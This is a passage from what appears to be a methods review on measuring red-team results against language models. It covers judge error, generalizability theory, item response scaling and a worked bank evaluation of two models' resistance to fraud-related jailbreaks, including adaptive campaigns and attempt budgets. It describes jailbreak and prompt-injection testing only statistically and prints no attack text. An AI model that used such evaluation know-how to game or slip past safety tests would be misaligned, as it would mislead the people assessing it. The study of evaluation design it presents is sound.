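Garbled text could realistically cause judge errors. Circuit Breakers is a defence that trains a model to produce meaningless output when it starts to give a harmful answer. Schwinn and colleagues note that this defence may make judging harder, though they didn't test it. *All you need to break LLMs* reports results for a target abbreviated as CB, probably a model with this defence. StrongREJECT flagged 65 responses to one attack, and people labelled all of them. The attack success rate was 36.7% according to the judge and 11.7% according to the human labels.

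Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, found that all four judges they tested were more accurate with defences in place. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 82% without a defence and 90% with one, and a GPT-4 judge's was 81% and 85%. They took 50 responses from each of ten experiments, but had picked four of the experiments because the automatic labels looked doubtful, and all four appear to belong to the undefended group. The difference may therefore come from harder cases in that group rather than from the defences.

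Luo and Han balanced the sample in each experiment between responses that automatic judges had labelled as successes and as failures. Their accuracy figures therefore don't give the error rates for the full data, and even a clear difference in accuracy wouldn't show which way a defence's score was biased. Finding the direction of the bias requires the judge's true and false positive rates, measured separately for the defended and undefended models on responses to the same attacks.

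## Estimating how much of a score comes from the model, the attacker and the judge

If several testers attack each model and several judges score the results, an analyst can estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the models, the testers and the judges. The standard method is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book on psychological measurement. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to writing tests, with students, tasks and raters as the sources of variation. In a red-team evaluation, these correspond to models, testers and judges, respectively.

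### Splitting a score into effects

Let $X_{mtj}$ be the ASR that judge $j$ reports for tester $t$'s attacks on model $m$. In a crossed design, every tester attacks every model and every judge scores every response. Each score is then a sum of effects:

$$X_{mtj} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_t + \nu_j + \nu_{mt} + \nu_{mj} + \nu_{tj} + \varepsilon_{mtj}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\nu_m$, $\nu_t$ and $\nu_j$ are the main effects of the model, the tester and the judge. The terms with two subscripts are interactions, and the residual $\varepsilon_{mtj}$ is what remains.

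Suppose one tester succeeds 50% of the time against model A and 40% against model B, while another succeeds 20% and 10% of the time. The testers differ by 30 points, but both find A 10 points weaker, so the difference between them is a main effect. If the second tester's rates were 10% against A and 20% against B, the testers would disagree about which model is weaker, and this would be a model×tester interaction. A judge's leniency is a main effect if it is the same for every model, and part of the model×judge interaction if it varies between models.

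A variance component is the variance of one of these effects across the population the study sampled from. In an invented example, the components are 0.010 for models, 0.012 for testers, 0.006 for model×tester, 0.004 for model×judge, 0.020 for the residual and zero for the other two. The standard deviation is then 10 percentage points for the models' true rates ($\sqrt{0.010} = 0.10$) and 11 points for the testers' average success rates.

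### The coefficient G

The generalizability coefficient $G$ is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that is due to the models themselves. With $n_t$ testers and $n_j$ judges in a crossed design,

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mt}}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mj}}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}{n_t n_j}}.$$

The tester component $\sigma^2_t$ does not appear, because a strong team raises every model's average by the same amount. With one tester and one judge,

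$$G = \frac{0.010}{0.010 + 0.006 + 0.004 + 0.020} = 0.25,$$

so three quarters of the variance between the models' scores has nothing to do with their robustness. With six testers and three judges, the denominator falls to 0.0134 and $G$ rises to 0.74. $G$ is also roughly the correlation to expect between these averages and those from a second study of the same models, with new testers and judges of the same kind.

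If each model instead has its own team of six testers, one model may get a stronger team than another. Tester differences no longer cancel, so $\sigma^2_t$ joins the error:

$$G = \frac{0.010}{0.010 + \dfrac{0.012 + 0.006}{6} + \dfrac{0.004}{3} + \dfrac{0.020}{18}} = 0.65.$$

Each model receives the same number of attacks and verdicts as before. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about 10 points with separate teams and about 8 with a shared team.

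Once an analyst has the components, the same formulas predict $G$ for designs that nobody has run yet. Psychometricians call this a decision study. For the invented components, the predictions are:

| Testers per model | Judges | G, same testers for every model | G, separate testers for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
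| 12 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Eighteen testers with one judge and six testers with three judges both produce 18 scores per model, but the second design is more reliable. With a single judge, $G$ cannot exceed 0.71, because adding testers does not reduce the $\sigma^2_{mj}$ term in the denominator. If each model has its own team of testers, an evaluator with three judges needs about twelve testers per model to match the reliability of six testers who test every model.

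$G$ applies to comparisons between models. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the formula for a second coefficient, $\Phi$, for claims about one model's level, where shared biases don't cancel. $\Phi$ adds the main effects of testers and judges to the error. In the example with six shared testers and three judges, $\Phi$ is 0.65 and $G$ is 0.74.

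### Estimating the components

Analysts usually work from mean squares, which measure how far the averages for each source spread out. With six testers and three judges, the invented components give expected mean squares of 0.242 for models, 0.038 for model×tester, 0.044 for model×judge and 0.020 for the residual. The spread between models contains some error from every other term that involves models, so the analyst subtracts it:

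$$\hat\sigma^2_m = \frac{MS_m - MS_{mt} - MS_{mj} + MS_{\varepsilon}}{n_t n_j} = \frac{0.242 - 0.038 - 0.044 + 0.020}{18} = 0.010.$$

In real data, the subtraction can give a negative number, which is impossible for a variance. Researchers usually replace it with zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does.

With one score for each combination of model, tester and judge, an analyst can't separate the three-way interaction from random error. If a model happens to give in to one tester more often than it would on a repeat, that luck counts as a model×tester interaction, because all the judges score the same responses. The analyst could tell luck from a real difference in how well the testers' methods suit the model only if testers attacked the same model more than once.

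An evaluation can't estimate the variance from a source that it holds constant. One judge working under one prompt therefore provides no information about judge variance, as Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. In Zhu's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 180 short answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. An evaluator who took this coefficient as a measure of the judge would rate an imperfect judge and a perfect one almost the same.

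### Models crossed with judges

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example with two of the three sources, the model and the judge. Five language models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a general conversation benchmark, and the same five models judged all the answers on a scale of 1 to 10. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash gave its own answers an average of 9.88 and those of Qwen 2.5 7B an average of 7.16, while Qwen gave both models an average of 8.02. Three different models ranked first, depending on the judge.

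In a rough decomposition of the 25 published averages, models account for about 40% of the variance, judges for just over 30%, and the interaction and residual together for just under 30%. $G$ is 0.57 for one judge and 0.87 for the average of all five.

The models judged themselves as well as each other, so some of the interaction may come from judges favouring their own answers. The test had no attackers and did not measure safety. But it shows that a large panel can make a mediocre comparison fairly reliable, provided the evaluator wants to measure the judges' average.

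### Judge variance in a safety benchmark

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) decomposes scores from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which also funded Messing's salary. Four models each answered 36 of the benchmark's demonstration prompts, and 141 responses remained after three were dropped. Three language models then judged each response several times, with different versions of the instructions and at different temperatures.

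Differences between the judges' average verdicts accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Another 20.8% came from differences between responses within the same hazard category, 16.7% from disagreements between judges over particular responses (item×judge), and 12.4% from prompt wording affecting judges differently. The main effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

The "prompt variants" behind that last figure must be rewordings of the judge's instructions, because each item in Messing's analysis is a prompt together with a response that was already fixed. Any effect of how a user or attacker words a request is part of the variance between items. The figure is therefore not evidence that the wording of an attack hardly matters, and it does not conflict with Karne's finding that softer wording raised compliance from 2% to 53%. The small main effect also doesn't capture the full effect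 of rewording the judge's instructions, since the 12.4% means that rewording them moved different judges' verdicts by different amounts.

The percentages are shares of the variance of the estimated overall safety rate, an average over all responses. Random variation between repeated verdicts is large for a single response but accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance of this average. A judge's leniency affects every response, so it doesn't average out. For the same reason, a confidence interval based on one judge can become less trustworthy as the data grow. On another dataset, which records human preferences between chatbots, Messing found that with 2,000 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the target value only 78% of the time.

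For AILuminate, he projects that using three judges and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one of each. The full experiment, with five versions and eight repeats, would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only a further 5%.

These results are more relevant to estimating a model's level of safety than to comparing models. A judge's leniency that is the same for all four models contributes to the 43.8% but cancels in a comparison. The model×judge interaction would not cancel, and Messing's analysis doesn't estimate it. The judge component is a good reason to use several judges, but its exact percentage is based on only three judges and isn't a reliable estimate for other benchmarks.

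### A safety score with a G of 0.251

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) estimated $G$ for a composite safety score. The study tested models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that add steps around a model, such as splitting a question among several copies of it. The benchmarks and scaffolds take the place of the testers and judges in the example above. The study had no attackers, and its analysis had no separate term for judges.

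With five models, $G$ was 0.251, and the variance between models was about 0.0007 (a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points). Together, these imply that the error in a model's composite score had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Most of the error came from the model×benchmark interaction, which made up 58.8% of the variance the analysis decomposed, so the models' order depended heavily on the benchmark. Gringras projects that using twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise $G$ to 0.51.

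However, the 95% interval for $G$ runs from 0.000 to 0.879. The estimate was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include a sixth model, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions. All three intervals also include zero. Gringras concludes that a single composite score can't justify a decision to release a model. That is reasonable because nobody has shown the score to be reliable, although the data do not show that it is unreliable either.

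A low $G$ can also mean that the models hardly differ. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a $G$ of 0.60 for one safety measure and attributes it to nearly every model scoring close to the maximum, not to disagreement between raters. In the invented example, $G$ was 0.74 with six testers and three judges. If the same team tested three models from one product line, and the variance between models was 0.001 instead of 0.010, $G$ would be 0.23 even though the testers and judges were just as good. Evaluators should therefore report the variance components as well as $G$.

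### Putting models and attacks on one scale

Averages are hard to compare when models face attacks of different strength. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, each attack is an item and a model answers it "correctly" by resisting. The probability that model $m$ resists attack $i$ is

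$$P(\text{resists}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}},$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's robustness and $b_i$ is the strength of the attack. When the two are equal, the model resists half the time. The discrimination $a_i$ sets how sharply the attack separates models that are more robust than $b_i$ from those that are less so.

Suppose $a_i = 1$ for every attack, model A has robustness 1, and model B has robustness 2. If A faces attacks of strength −1 and B faces attacks of strength 2, their ASRs will be 12% and 50%, and A will look much safer. An analyst who knows the attack strengths from earlier tests on other models can correctly rank B as more robust.

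The scale can also distinguish between models that score near the top of a benchmark. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted this kind of statistical model to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, a set of 1,000 attacks by human red-teamers, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. Two models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 were nearly five units apart on the estimated scale.

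There is good evidence that the first model is less safe on these items, since it failed about 43 of them, but the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. The best model's score of 0.999 on 1,000 items means a single unsafe response, and the information an item gives about $\theta$ is $a_i^2 P(1-P)$, which is close to zero when the model almost always resists. One or two more failures could move that model a long way down the scale.

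The Rasch model, the simplest item response model, gives every item the same discrimination. Spagliardi and colleagues rejected it because some safety items separate models much more sharply than others. When discrimination varies, the ranking of two attacks can depend on which model they target. Suppose two attacks both have a strength of 0, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5. A model with a robustness of 1 resists the first 88% of the time and the second 62%, while a model with a robustness of −1 resists them 12% and 38% of the time. The second attack therefore works better on the more robust model, and the first works better on the weaker one.

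### Adding the tester and the judge

The many-facet Rasch model adds further terms to the scale. For a red-team evaluation it could take the form

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{judged resisted})}{P(\text{judged successful})} = \theta_m - b_i - s_t - \lambda_j,$$

where $b_i$ is now how easy it is to get an answer to request $i$, $s_t$ is the tester's skill and $\lambda_j$ is the judge's readiness to count a success. Psychometricians call the judge's term severity.

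Researchers have used such models to study raters of other kinds of text. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to ratings that people and language models gave to summaries, with terms for the quality of the summary, the severity of the rater and the aspect being rated. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does the same for ratings of hate speech. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve judges scored essays from a Brazilian university entrance exam, and the harshest and most lenient judges differed in severity by 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

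Working in log odds changes what counts as an interaction. Suppose a tester with a skill of 1 attacks two models with robustness 2 and 5, using requests with $b_i = 0$. A judge with a severity of 0 reports ASRs of 27% and 1.8%, and a judge with a severity of 1 reports 50% and 4.7%. The second judge's ASR is 23 percentage points higher for the first model but only 3 points higher for the second, which a decomposition of raw ASRs would treat as a model×judge interaction. In log odds, the judges differ by exactly 1 for both models, so there is no interaction. Some of the interaction in a raw decomposition may therefore arise only because percentages are bounded at 0 and 100.

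A constant severity does not describe every judge, though. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, even a perfectly robust model will get an ASR of about 1%, whereas under the formula the score could fall towards zero. *Rating the Raters* explains that, in the Rasch tradition, a poor fit may indicate a problem with the items, the raters or the construct, and the analyst should investigate it before trying a more flexible formula.

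The statistical model also can't separate a model's robustness from its attackers' skill when the teams' targets don't overlap. If team A attacks only model A and team B attacks only model B, adding 1 to model A's robustness and 1 to the skill of everyone on team A leaves every prediction unchanged. A high ASR could then come from a weak model or a strong team, and more data from the same design wouldn't show which. To separate the two, some testers have to attack both models, or both teams have to attack a third.

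### One kind of safety or three

Each of these methods can give a model a single safety score. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether one score is enough. They fitted a separate item response model to each of eight safety benchmarks and looked for common factors in the abilities of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

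They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests on the HarmBench and SORRY-Bench benchmarks also refused more harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 between the safety scores. In an average of all eight benchmarks, a tendency to refuse therefore raises some of the scores and lowers others. This could also explain a low $G$ like the one Gringras found, since a composite of benchmarks that measure different things will rank models differently when the mix of benchmarks changes. Adding benchmarks would make such a composite more stable, but it would still combine measures of different things.

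Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three, because one version of a standard test supported two and another supported three. The factors also match the way the benchmarks were scored. The four benchmarks in the refusal factor all use language models as judges. The two in the truthfulness factor use a text-comparison model and a classifier. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which define the contextual harm factor, are the only two that search responses for set phrases.

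AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests much like those in HarmBench, so we would expect it to group with the refusal benchmarks. The third factor may therefore reflect the phrase-matching judge as much as any kind of harm. Scoring all eight benchmarks with each type of judge would show whether the factors depend on the judge.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

Most studies include too few models to estimate $G$ precisely. In the invented example with six testers and three judges, the true $G$ is 0.74. Suppose the study includes five models, the effects are normally distributed, and the analyst knows every mean square exactly except the one for models. In 95% of such studies, the estimate of $G$ would still fall between 0 and 0.91. With 30 models, the range would be 0.54 to 0.84. Extra prompts or verdicts don't solve this problem, so Gringras could run 60,112 evaluations and still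 get an interval that covers nearly every possible value.

Attacks that resemble one another cause the opposite error, a $G$ that is too high. Suppose an evaluator has 30 attacks, ten paraphrases of each of three methods, and paraphrases of the same method always give the same result. If the model component is 0.010 and the model×attack component is 0.030, treating the 30 attacks as independent gives a $G$ of 0.91. The correct value is 0.50, because there are only three distinct attacks. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a real case from research on models' internal activity, which used 36 prompt wrappers built by combining two sets of six. Treating the wrappers as independent gave a coefficient of 0.629, while an analysis that accounted for how they were built gave 0.257.

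No published study appears to have crossed models, attackers and judges to estimate all of their variance components, so how much each contributes to a typical red-team score is still unknown. The closest is *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which analysed 20,812 attacks and responses with separate terms for the target model, the template for the attack instructions and the area of risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged every response, so the study can't estimate a judge component. Schwinn and colleagues' audit included several models, attacks and judges, but reported the judges' accuracy rather than variance components.

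Even a fully crossed design would not detect a bias that all the judges share. Zhu and colleagues measure each judge's leniency relative to the panel's average, so an error shared by the whole panel becomes part of the model's score. If three judges each miss the same fifth of the real successes, they agree perfectly and the estimated judge component is zero.

A shared bias that affects some models more than others is worse, because it makes the evaluation look more reliable. Suppose all three judges mistake some models' style of refusal for compliance, and this adds a variance of 0.005 to the models' scores. Since the judges agree, the analysis attributes the extra variance to the models. The model component rises from 0.010 to 0.015 and $G$ from 0.74 to 0.81, although judge error now makes up a third of the apparent variance in robustness. Testers who all know the same developer's models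 can have the same effect. Only evidence from outside the panel, such as careful human labels or attacks by people with a different background, can reveal this kind of bias.

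## Designing an evaluation to reduce these effects

Suppose a bank wants to run its public chat service on one of two language models, A and B, and worries that people will use the service to prepare scams. Its evaluation team has several hundred hours of expert time to compare them. Following the comparison from plan to report shows what each precaution requires and which errors remain.

### The claim and the number of goals

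The team first writes down the claim it wants to test: experienced attackers with half an hour and ten responses per goal can achieve fewer goals against model A than against model B, where achieving a goal means getting material that breaks the bank's fraud policy. This fixes the goals, the attackers, the attempt budget and the success criterion. Where a policy governs behaviour, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest treating an expert's ruling on whether the response violates that policy as the ideal verdict. The bank therefore needs a policy precise enough for two fraud specialists to reach the same ruling.

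Agreeing on the claim takes a few meetings, but it stops the team from choosing an attempt budget or scoring cutoff after seeing which model that choice favours. Kaur recommends registering the harm categories, the rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling plan and the decision rule in advance. The claim may still be too narrow. If professional fraudsters would spend a month attacking the bank's service, for example, half-hour attacks underrepresent them.

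The team also has to decide whether the claim covers only the goals in the test or all similar goals. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3). They call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions of the same kind "generalized accuracy".

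A claim about only the tested goals needs a different margin of error from a claim about all similar goals. Suppose a team draws ten responses to each of 300 goals. Each response has a 50% chance of success for 30 of the goals and no chance for the other 270, so the attack success rate is 5%. The standard error is about 0.3 percentage points if the claim covers only these 300 goals. It is about 0.9 points if the claim covers all similar goals, because another sample of goals might include more or fewer vulnerable ones. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

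The bank's claim is about fraud requests in general, so it needs the wider margin of error. Keller and colleagues show that generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the effects of models and questions together, can often narrow that margin but require extra assumptions. They tested this on 22 language models and three ordinary benchmarks. A red team using the method would have to add terms for testers and judges.

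The number of goals depends on the difference the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between ASRs of 30% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 290 independent goals per model, so it chooses 300. Detecting a change in the rate of rare failures takes far more. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with the same probability takes about 3,700 prompts per model, even with a less demanding one-sided test.

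### Requests and baselines

Two fraud specialists independently read 450 candidate requests and keep those for which full compliance would clearly break the policy. At four minutes per request, this takes them 60 hours together and leaves 300 requests. Screening removes the harmless prompts that inflate an ASR, but the final set still includes only the kinds of scam its writers thought of. The team words a third of the requests bluntly, a third directly and a third indirectly, and uses the same wording for both models, so the result doesn't depend on a single style.

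Each request describes a different scam, because near-duplicates add little information. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts in a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 30 families of ten prompts and $\rho = 0.1$, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones.

The team then sends each plain request to each model ten times. A model's average failure rate over all these responses is its unattacked baseline. The share of goals with at least one failure in ten responses is its plain-resampling baseline. If an attack with ten attempts does no better than this, repetition alone could explain its success.

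Both baselines come from the same 6,000 responses, which are easy to generate but still need judging. The baselines separate the effect of the attacks from the effects of the requests and of repetition, but they don't show whether a model refuses because a request is harmful or because it contains a familiar phrase.

### Identical attacks and adapted attacks

Using the same attacks on both models keeps their scores comparable but can miss a weakness that only one model has. Attacks adapted to each model can find that weakness, but the scores then depend on how well the testers searched. The team therefore runs both kinds of test and reports the results separately.

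For the common set, the team prepares ten attacks per goal and sends each one once to both models. It develops them on a third model from a different developer, so that they aren't tuned to either A or B, and keeps them secret so that developers can't train on them. Chouldechova and colleagues use "transfer attack" for an attack built on one model and used on another, and "direct attack" for one built on the target itself. The common set removes differences in attacker skill from the comparison. It takes a few weeks to prepare, and the resulting score applies only to transfer attacks of these kinds.

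The second test covers direct attacks, with testers changing their approach after seeing each reply. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break defences originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each goal, the bank's testers run one campaign against each model, meaning a series of attempts that may build on one another. With 300 goals, two models and half an hour per campaign, testing takes 300 hours.

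Effort has to be equal across models in preparation as well as testing. Every tester gets the same practice time on each model and the same limit of ten responses and 30 minutes per campaign. The clock stops while the model is writing, because otherwise testers would have less time to attack a slow model. Testers use all ten responses even after an apparent success, so that a mistaken verdict can't end a search early and the experts have several responses to check. If a program did the searching, the team would give it the same number of queries and the same tuning time on each model, and run it several times from different starting points.

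Equal effort doesn't guarantee an equally good search. The testers may simply have had better ideas for attacking one model.

A fixed set of attacks and an attack program can rank models differently. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that, on a fixed set of 1,130 prompt-injection attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 5.9% chance against Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 did better in a coding test with an attack program, which succeeded at least once in 7 of 40 scenarios against Sonnet 5 and 13 of 40 against Opus 5, both with extended thinking. The gap in the coding test could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal.

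Anthropic describes the coding test as adaptive, but the attack program had been tuned on earlier models before Anthropic transferred it to the new ones. If Opus 4.8 was one of those earlier models, that tuning may partly explain why attacks succeeded in 23 scenarios against it and 13 against Opus 5. An evaluator who wants equal effort would tune the program on each model for the same amount of time.

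### Assigning testers and hiding the models' names

The bank hires 20 experienced testers and has them all attack a third model with weak safeguards as a qualifying test. It pairs testers with similar results and gives each pair 30 goals. A coin toss assigns the roles within each pair.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Tester 1 | Model A, goals 1–15 | Model B, goals 16–30 |
| Tester 2 | Model B, goals 1–15 | Model A, goals 16–30 |

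Each tester attacks both models equally often, so a strong tester raises both scores. No tester pursues the same goal twice, so nobody can reuse an attack that achieved that goal on the other model. The order of the models is also balanced, so if practice helps equally against both, it raises their average scores by the same amount.

This schedule takes no more testing time than two separate teams would, but every tester needs access to both models and has to stay for both halves. It can't remove unequal carry-over, which occurs if the methods testers learn on A help them against B more than the reverse. The team can check for this by looking at the first half alone, although that leaves only 150 campaigns per model.

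Testers see the models labelled only as "Model 1" and "Model 2", in the same interface, with product names removed from the replies. This stops a tester from trying harder against a model they expect to be weak. Some testers will recognise a model by its style, so the team asks everyone at the end to guess which was which, and concludes that the blinding failed if, for example, 18 of 20 are right.

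Hiding the model's name from testers suits the bank because its attackers may not know which model runs the service. Attackers of a developer's own product usually know which model they face and can look up published methods for breaking it. In that case, hiding the name would make the test easier for the model than real use.

Judges don't need to know which model produced a response, so the team mixes responses from both models and all three kinds of test, removes the models' names, and hides the automatic verdicts from the human experts. This takes a little programming and prevents experts from being stricter with the model they trust less. A judge can still react to a model's style, which the team can detect only with labeled responses from each model.

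The team logs every response, including failures and outages, with the time, tester, model version, settings and verdict. It restarts any campaign that an outage interrupts. Analysts can later use the complete log to calculate the ASR for any budget from one to ten attempts, or to look for signs that testers improved with practice. They could do neither with a log of successes alone. The main drawback is that the log needs secure storage, because it contains harmful text and details of how individual testers work.

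### How many responses people should label

An automatic judge scores all 18,000 responses. The team chooses this judge by running a small pilot in which several candidate judges score the same responses, as Messing recommends. A judge whose average verdict is far from the others' may need recalibrating or replacing. If the judges agree on average but disagree on particular responses, those responses need closer review.

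The team then measures the chosen judge's errors against human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends tuning the judge on separate data and randomly choosing the items to label, independently for each group being compared. Here the groups are the six combinations of two models and three tests, because the judge may make different mistakes in each.

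Suppose the pilot puts the false positive rate (FPR) near 0.10, and the team wants to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The number of truly unsuccessful responses it needs is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{0.05^2} \approx 139.$$

The team needs 139 unsuccessful responses for each of the six combinations of model and test, or 834 in total. It has to label more responses than this because it can't know in advance which ones are unsuccessful. If 13% of responses are real successes, the team needs to label a random sample of about 160 per combination to get 139 unsuccessful ones.

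That sample would contain only about 21 successes, so an estimated true positive rate (TPR) of 0.85 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Smaller samples would have wider margins. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) includes simulations with an average of 20 human labels, which would include only two successes on average if the true success rate were 10%.

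Even 139 labeled failures give only a rough corrected ASR. An error of 0.05 in the FPR moves it by about 6 points when the true ASR is 10% and the TPR is 0.85. Narrowing the margin of error on the FPR to 0.02 takes about 865 labeled failures. Having the judge score more responses can't replace these labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) separates the uncertainty in a corrected score into a part from the automatic verdicts and a part from the human labels, and only the first part shrinks as the number of automatic verdicts grows.

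The team can use its labels more efficiently by sampling separately from the responses the judge flagged and those it rejected. Labelling 150 of each gives these results for the common attack set, with 3,000 responses per model:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 450 (15.0%) | 600 (20.0%) |
| Real successes among 150 flagged | 100 | 90 |
| Real successes among 150 rejected | 12 | 3 |
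| Estimated successes among all flagged | 300 | 360 |
| Estimated successes among all rejected | 204 | 48 |
| Estimated success rate | 16.8% | 13.6% |

According to the judge, A is 5 points more robust than B. If experts check only the responses the judge flagged, the estimated attack success rates are 10% for A and 12% for B, so A still looks more robust. Checking the unflagged responses as well reverses the ranking, because the judge missed about 40% of the successful attacks on A but only 12% of those on B. This could happen if A often apologises before complying. An evaluator who never samples unflagged responses can't discover such a difference.

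B's new lead of 3.2 points is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the common set doesn't show which model is more robust per attempt. The largest uncertainty comes from the rejected responses. Three successes among 150 are compatible with about 10 to 140 missed successes in B's full set of 2,400 rejections. If the team can label more responses, most of them should come from the rejected set.

Labelling 300 responses for each of the six combinations takes two experts about 120 hours in total, if each spends two minutes on a response. The any-of-ten scores need further checking because each of the ten responses is another chance for a false positive, so the experts read the flagged responses to each goal until they confirm a success. Their labels reduce the effect of the judge's errors, but the experts may make the same mistakes as each other, for example if neither can tell whether a piece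 of code works.

### The bank's report

After this checking, the team has an any-of-ten result for each test.

| Test | Model A | Model B | A minus B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, repeated | 24 of 300 (8%) | 21 of 300 (7%) | 1 point (−3 to 5) |
| Common attack set | 96 of 300 (32%) | 87 of 300 (29%) | 3 points (−4 to 10) |
| Adaptive search | 84 of 300 (28%) | 126 of 300 (42%) | −14 points (−22 to −6) |

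The adaptive search matches the bank's claim most closely, and A does better on it. In the other rows, repetition alone achieves few goals on either model, so the attacks account for most of the successes. The models do about equally well against attacks the team developed elsewhere, and B's extra weakness appears only when testers can react to its replies.

Combining the two attack tests would make the conclusion depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. With equal weights, the averages are 30% for A and 35.5% for B. If the common set gets 90% of the weight, they are 31.6% and 30.3%, so B looks slightly more robust.

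The intervals treat all campaigns as independent, although each tester ran 30 of them. If some testers were particularly good at attacking B, the interval for the adaptive search is too narrow. A more cautious analyst would calculate the difference between the models for each tester and base the interval on the spread of those 20 differences. The scores for the common set are probably too low, especially for A, since a goal counts as a failure if the judge missed every success on it.

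Readers need more than the table to interpret these results. Kaur's reporting template includes the exact number of successes and trials, what counts as a trial, the number of responses per prompt, and the correlation between related trials. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's prompt, version and cutoff, and suggest scoring the responses with a second judge to see whether the conclusion holds. The bank can publish all of this without releasing any attack text.

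### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the bank adds a filter to model A and sends it one attack for each of the 300 goals, and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

If 300 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. This result doesn't rule out a rate of 0.1%, since a system with that rate would still withstand all 300 attempts 74% of the time. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,000 attempts to reduce that probability to 5%.

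The bound depends on what counts as an attempt. If the 300 responses came from 30 adaptive campaigns of ten, Kaur would count 30 trials, because each message in a campaign depends on the replies before it. The upper bound on the success rate per campaign would then be about 9.5%. Related prompts also make the bound too low, so Kaur recommends a statistical model that accounts for their correlation.

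If the judge detects only half of the real successes, the bound rises to about 2%. The experts can lower it by checking a large sample of the responses the judge rejected.

Even with a perfect judge, the bound covers only attacks drawn in the same way from the same population. Kaur gives an extreme example in which the system fails on one kind of request that the test almost never includes but that makes up almost all real use, so the test could find no failures. Likewise, the results from the bank's 300 attacks don't bound how often an adaptive attacker would succeed against the filter.

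Zero successes may also mean that the attacks were weak. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, a reference model that evaluators know can produce the harmful output. The bank can use the weakly protected model from its qualifying test. If the same attacks fail against that model, their failure against A is no evidence that the filter works. The control adds only a few hundred responses. However, success against a weak model doesn't prove that the attacks are strong enough to test a better one.

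How much evidence the bank needs depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Kaur considers a decision-maker who thinks a system's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and that deploying it at the higher rate would be 100 times as bad as delaying it unnecessarily. This decision-maker would need to see 915 attempts without a success before deploying. If both rates were ten times lower, the number would be 9,204.

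### What developers and institutes disclose

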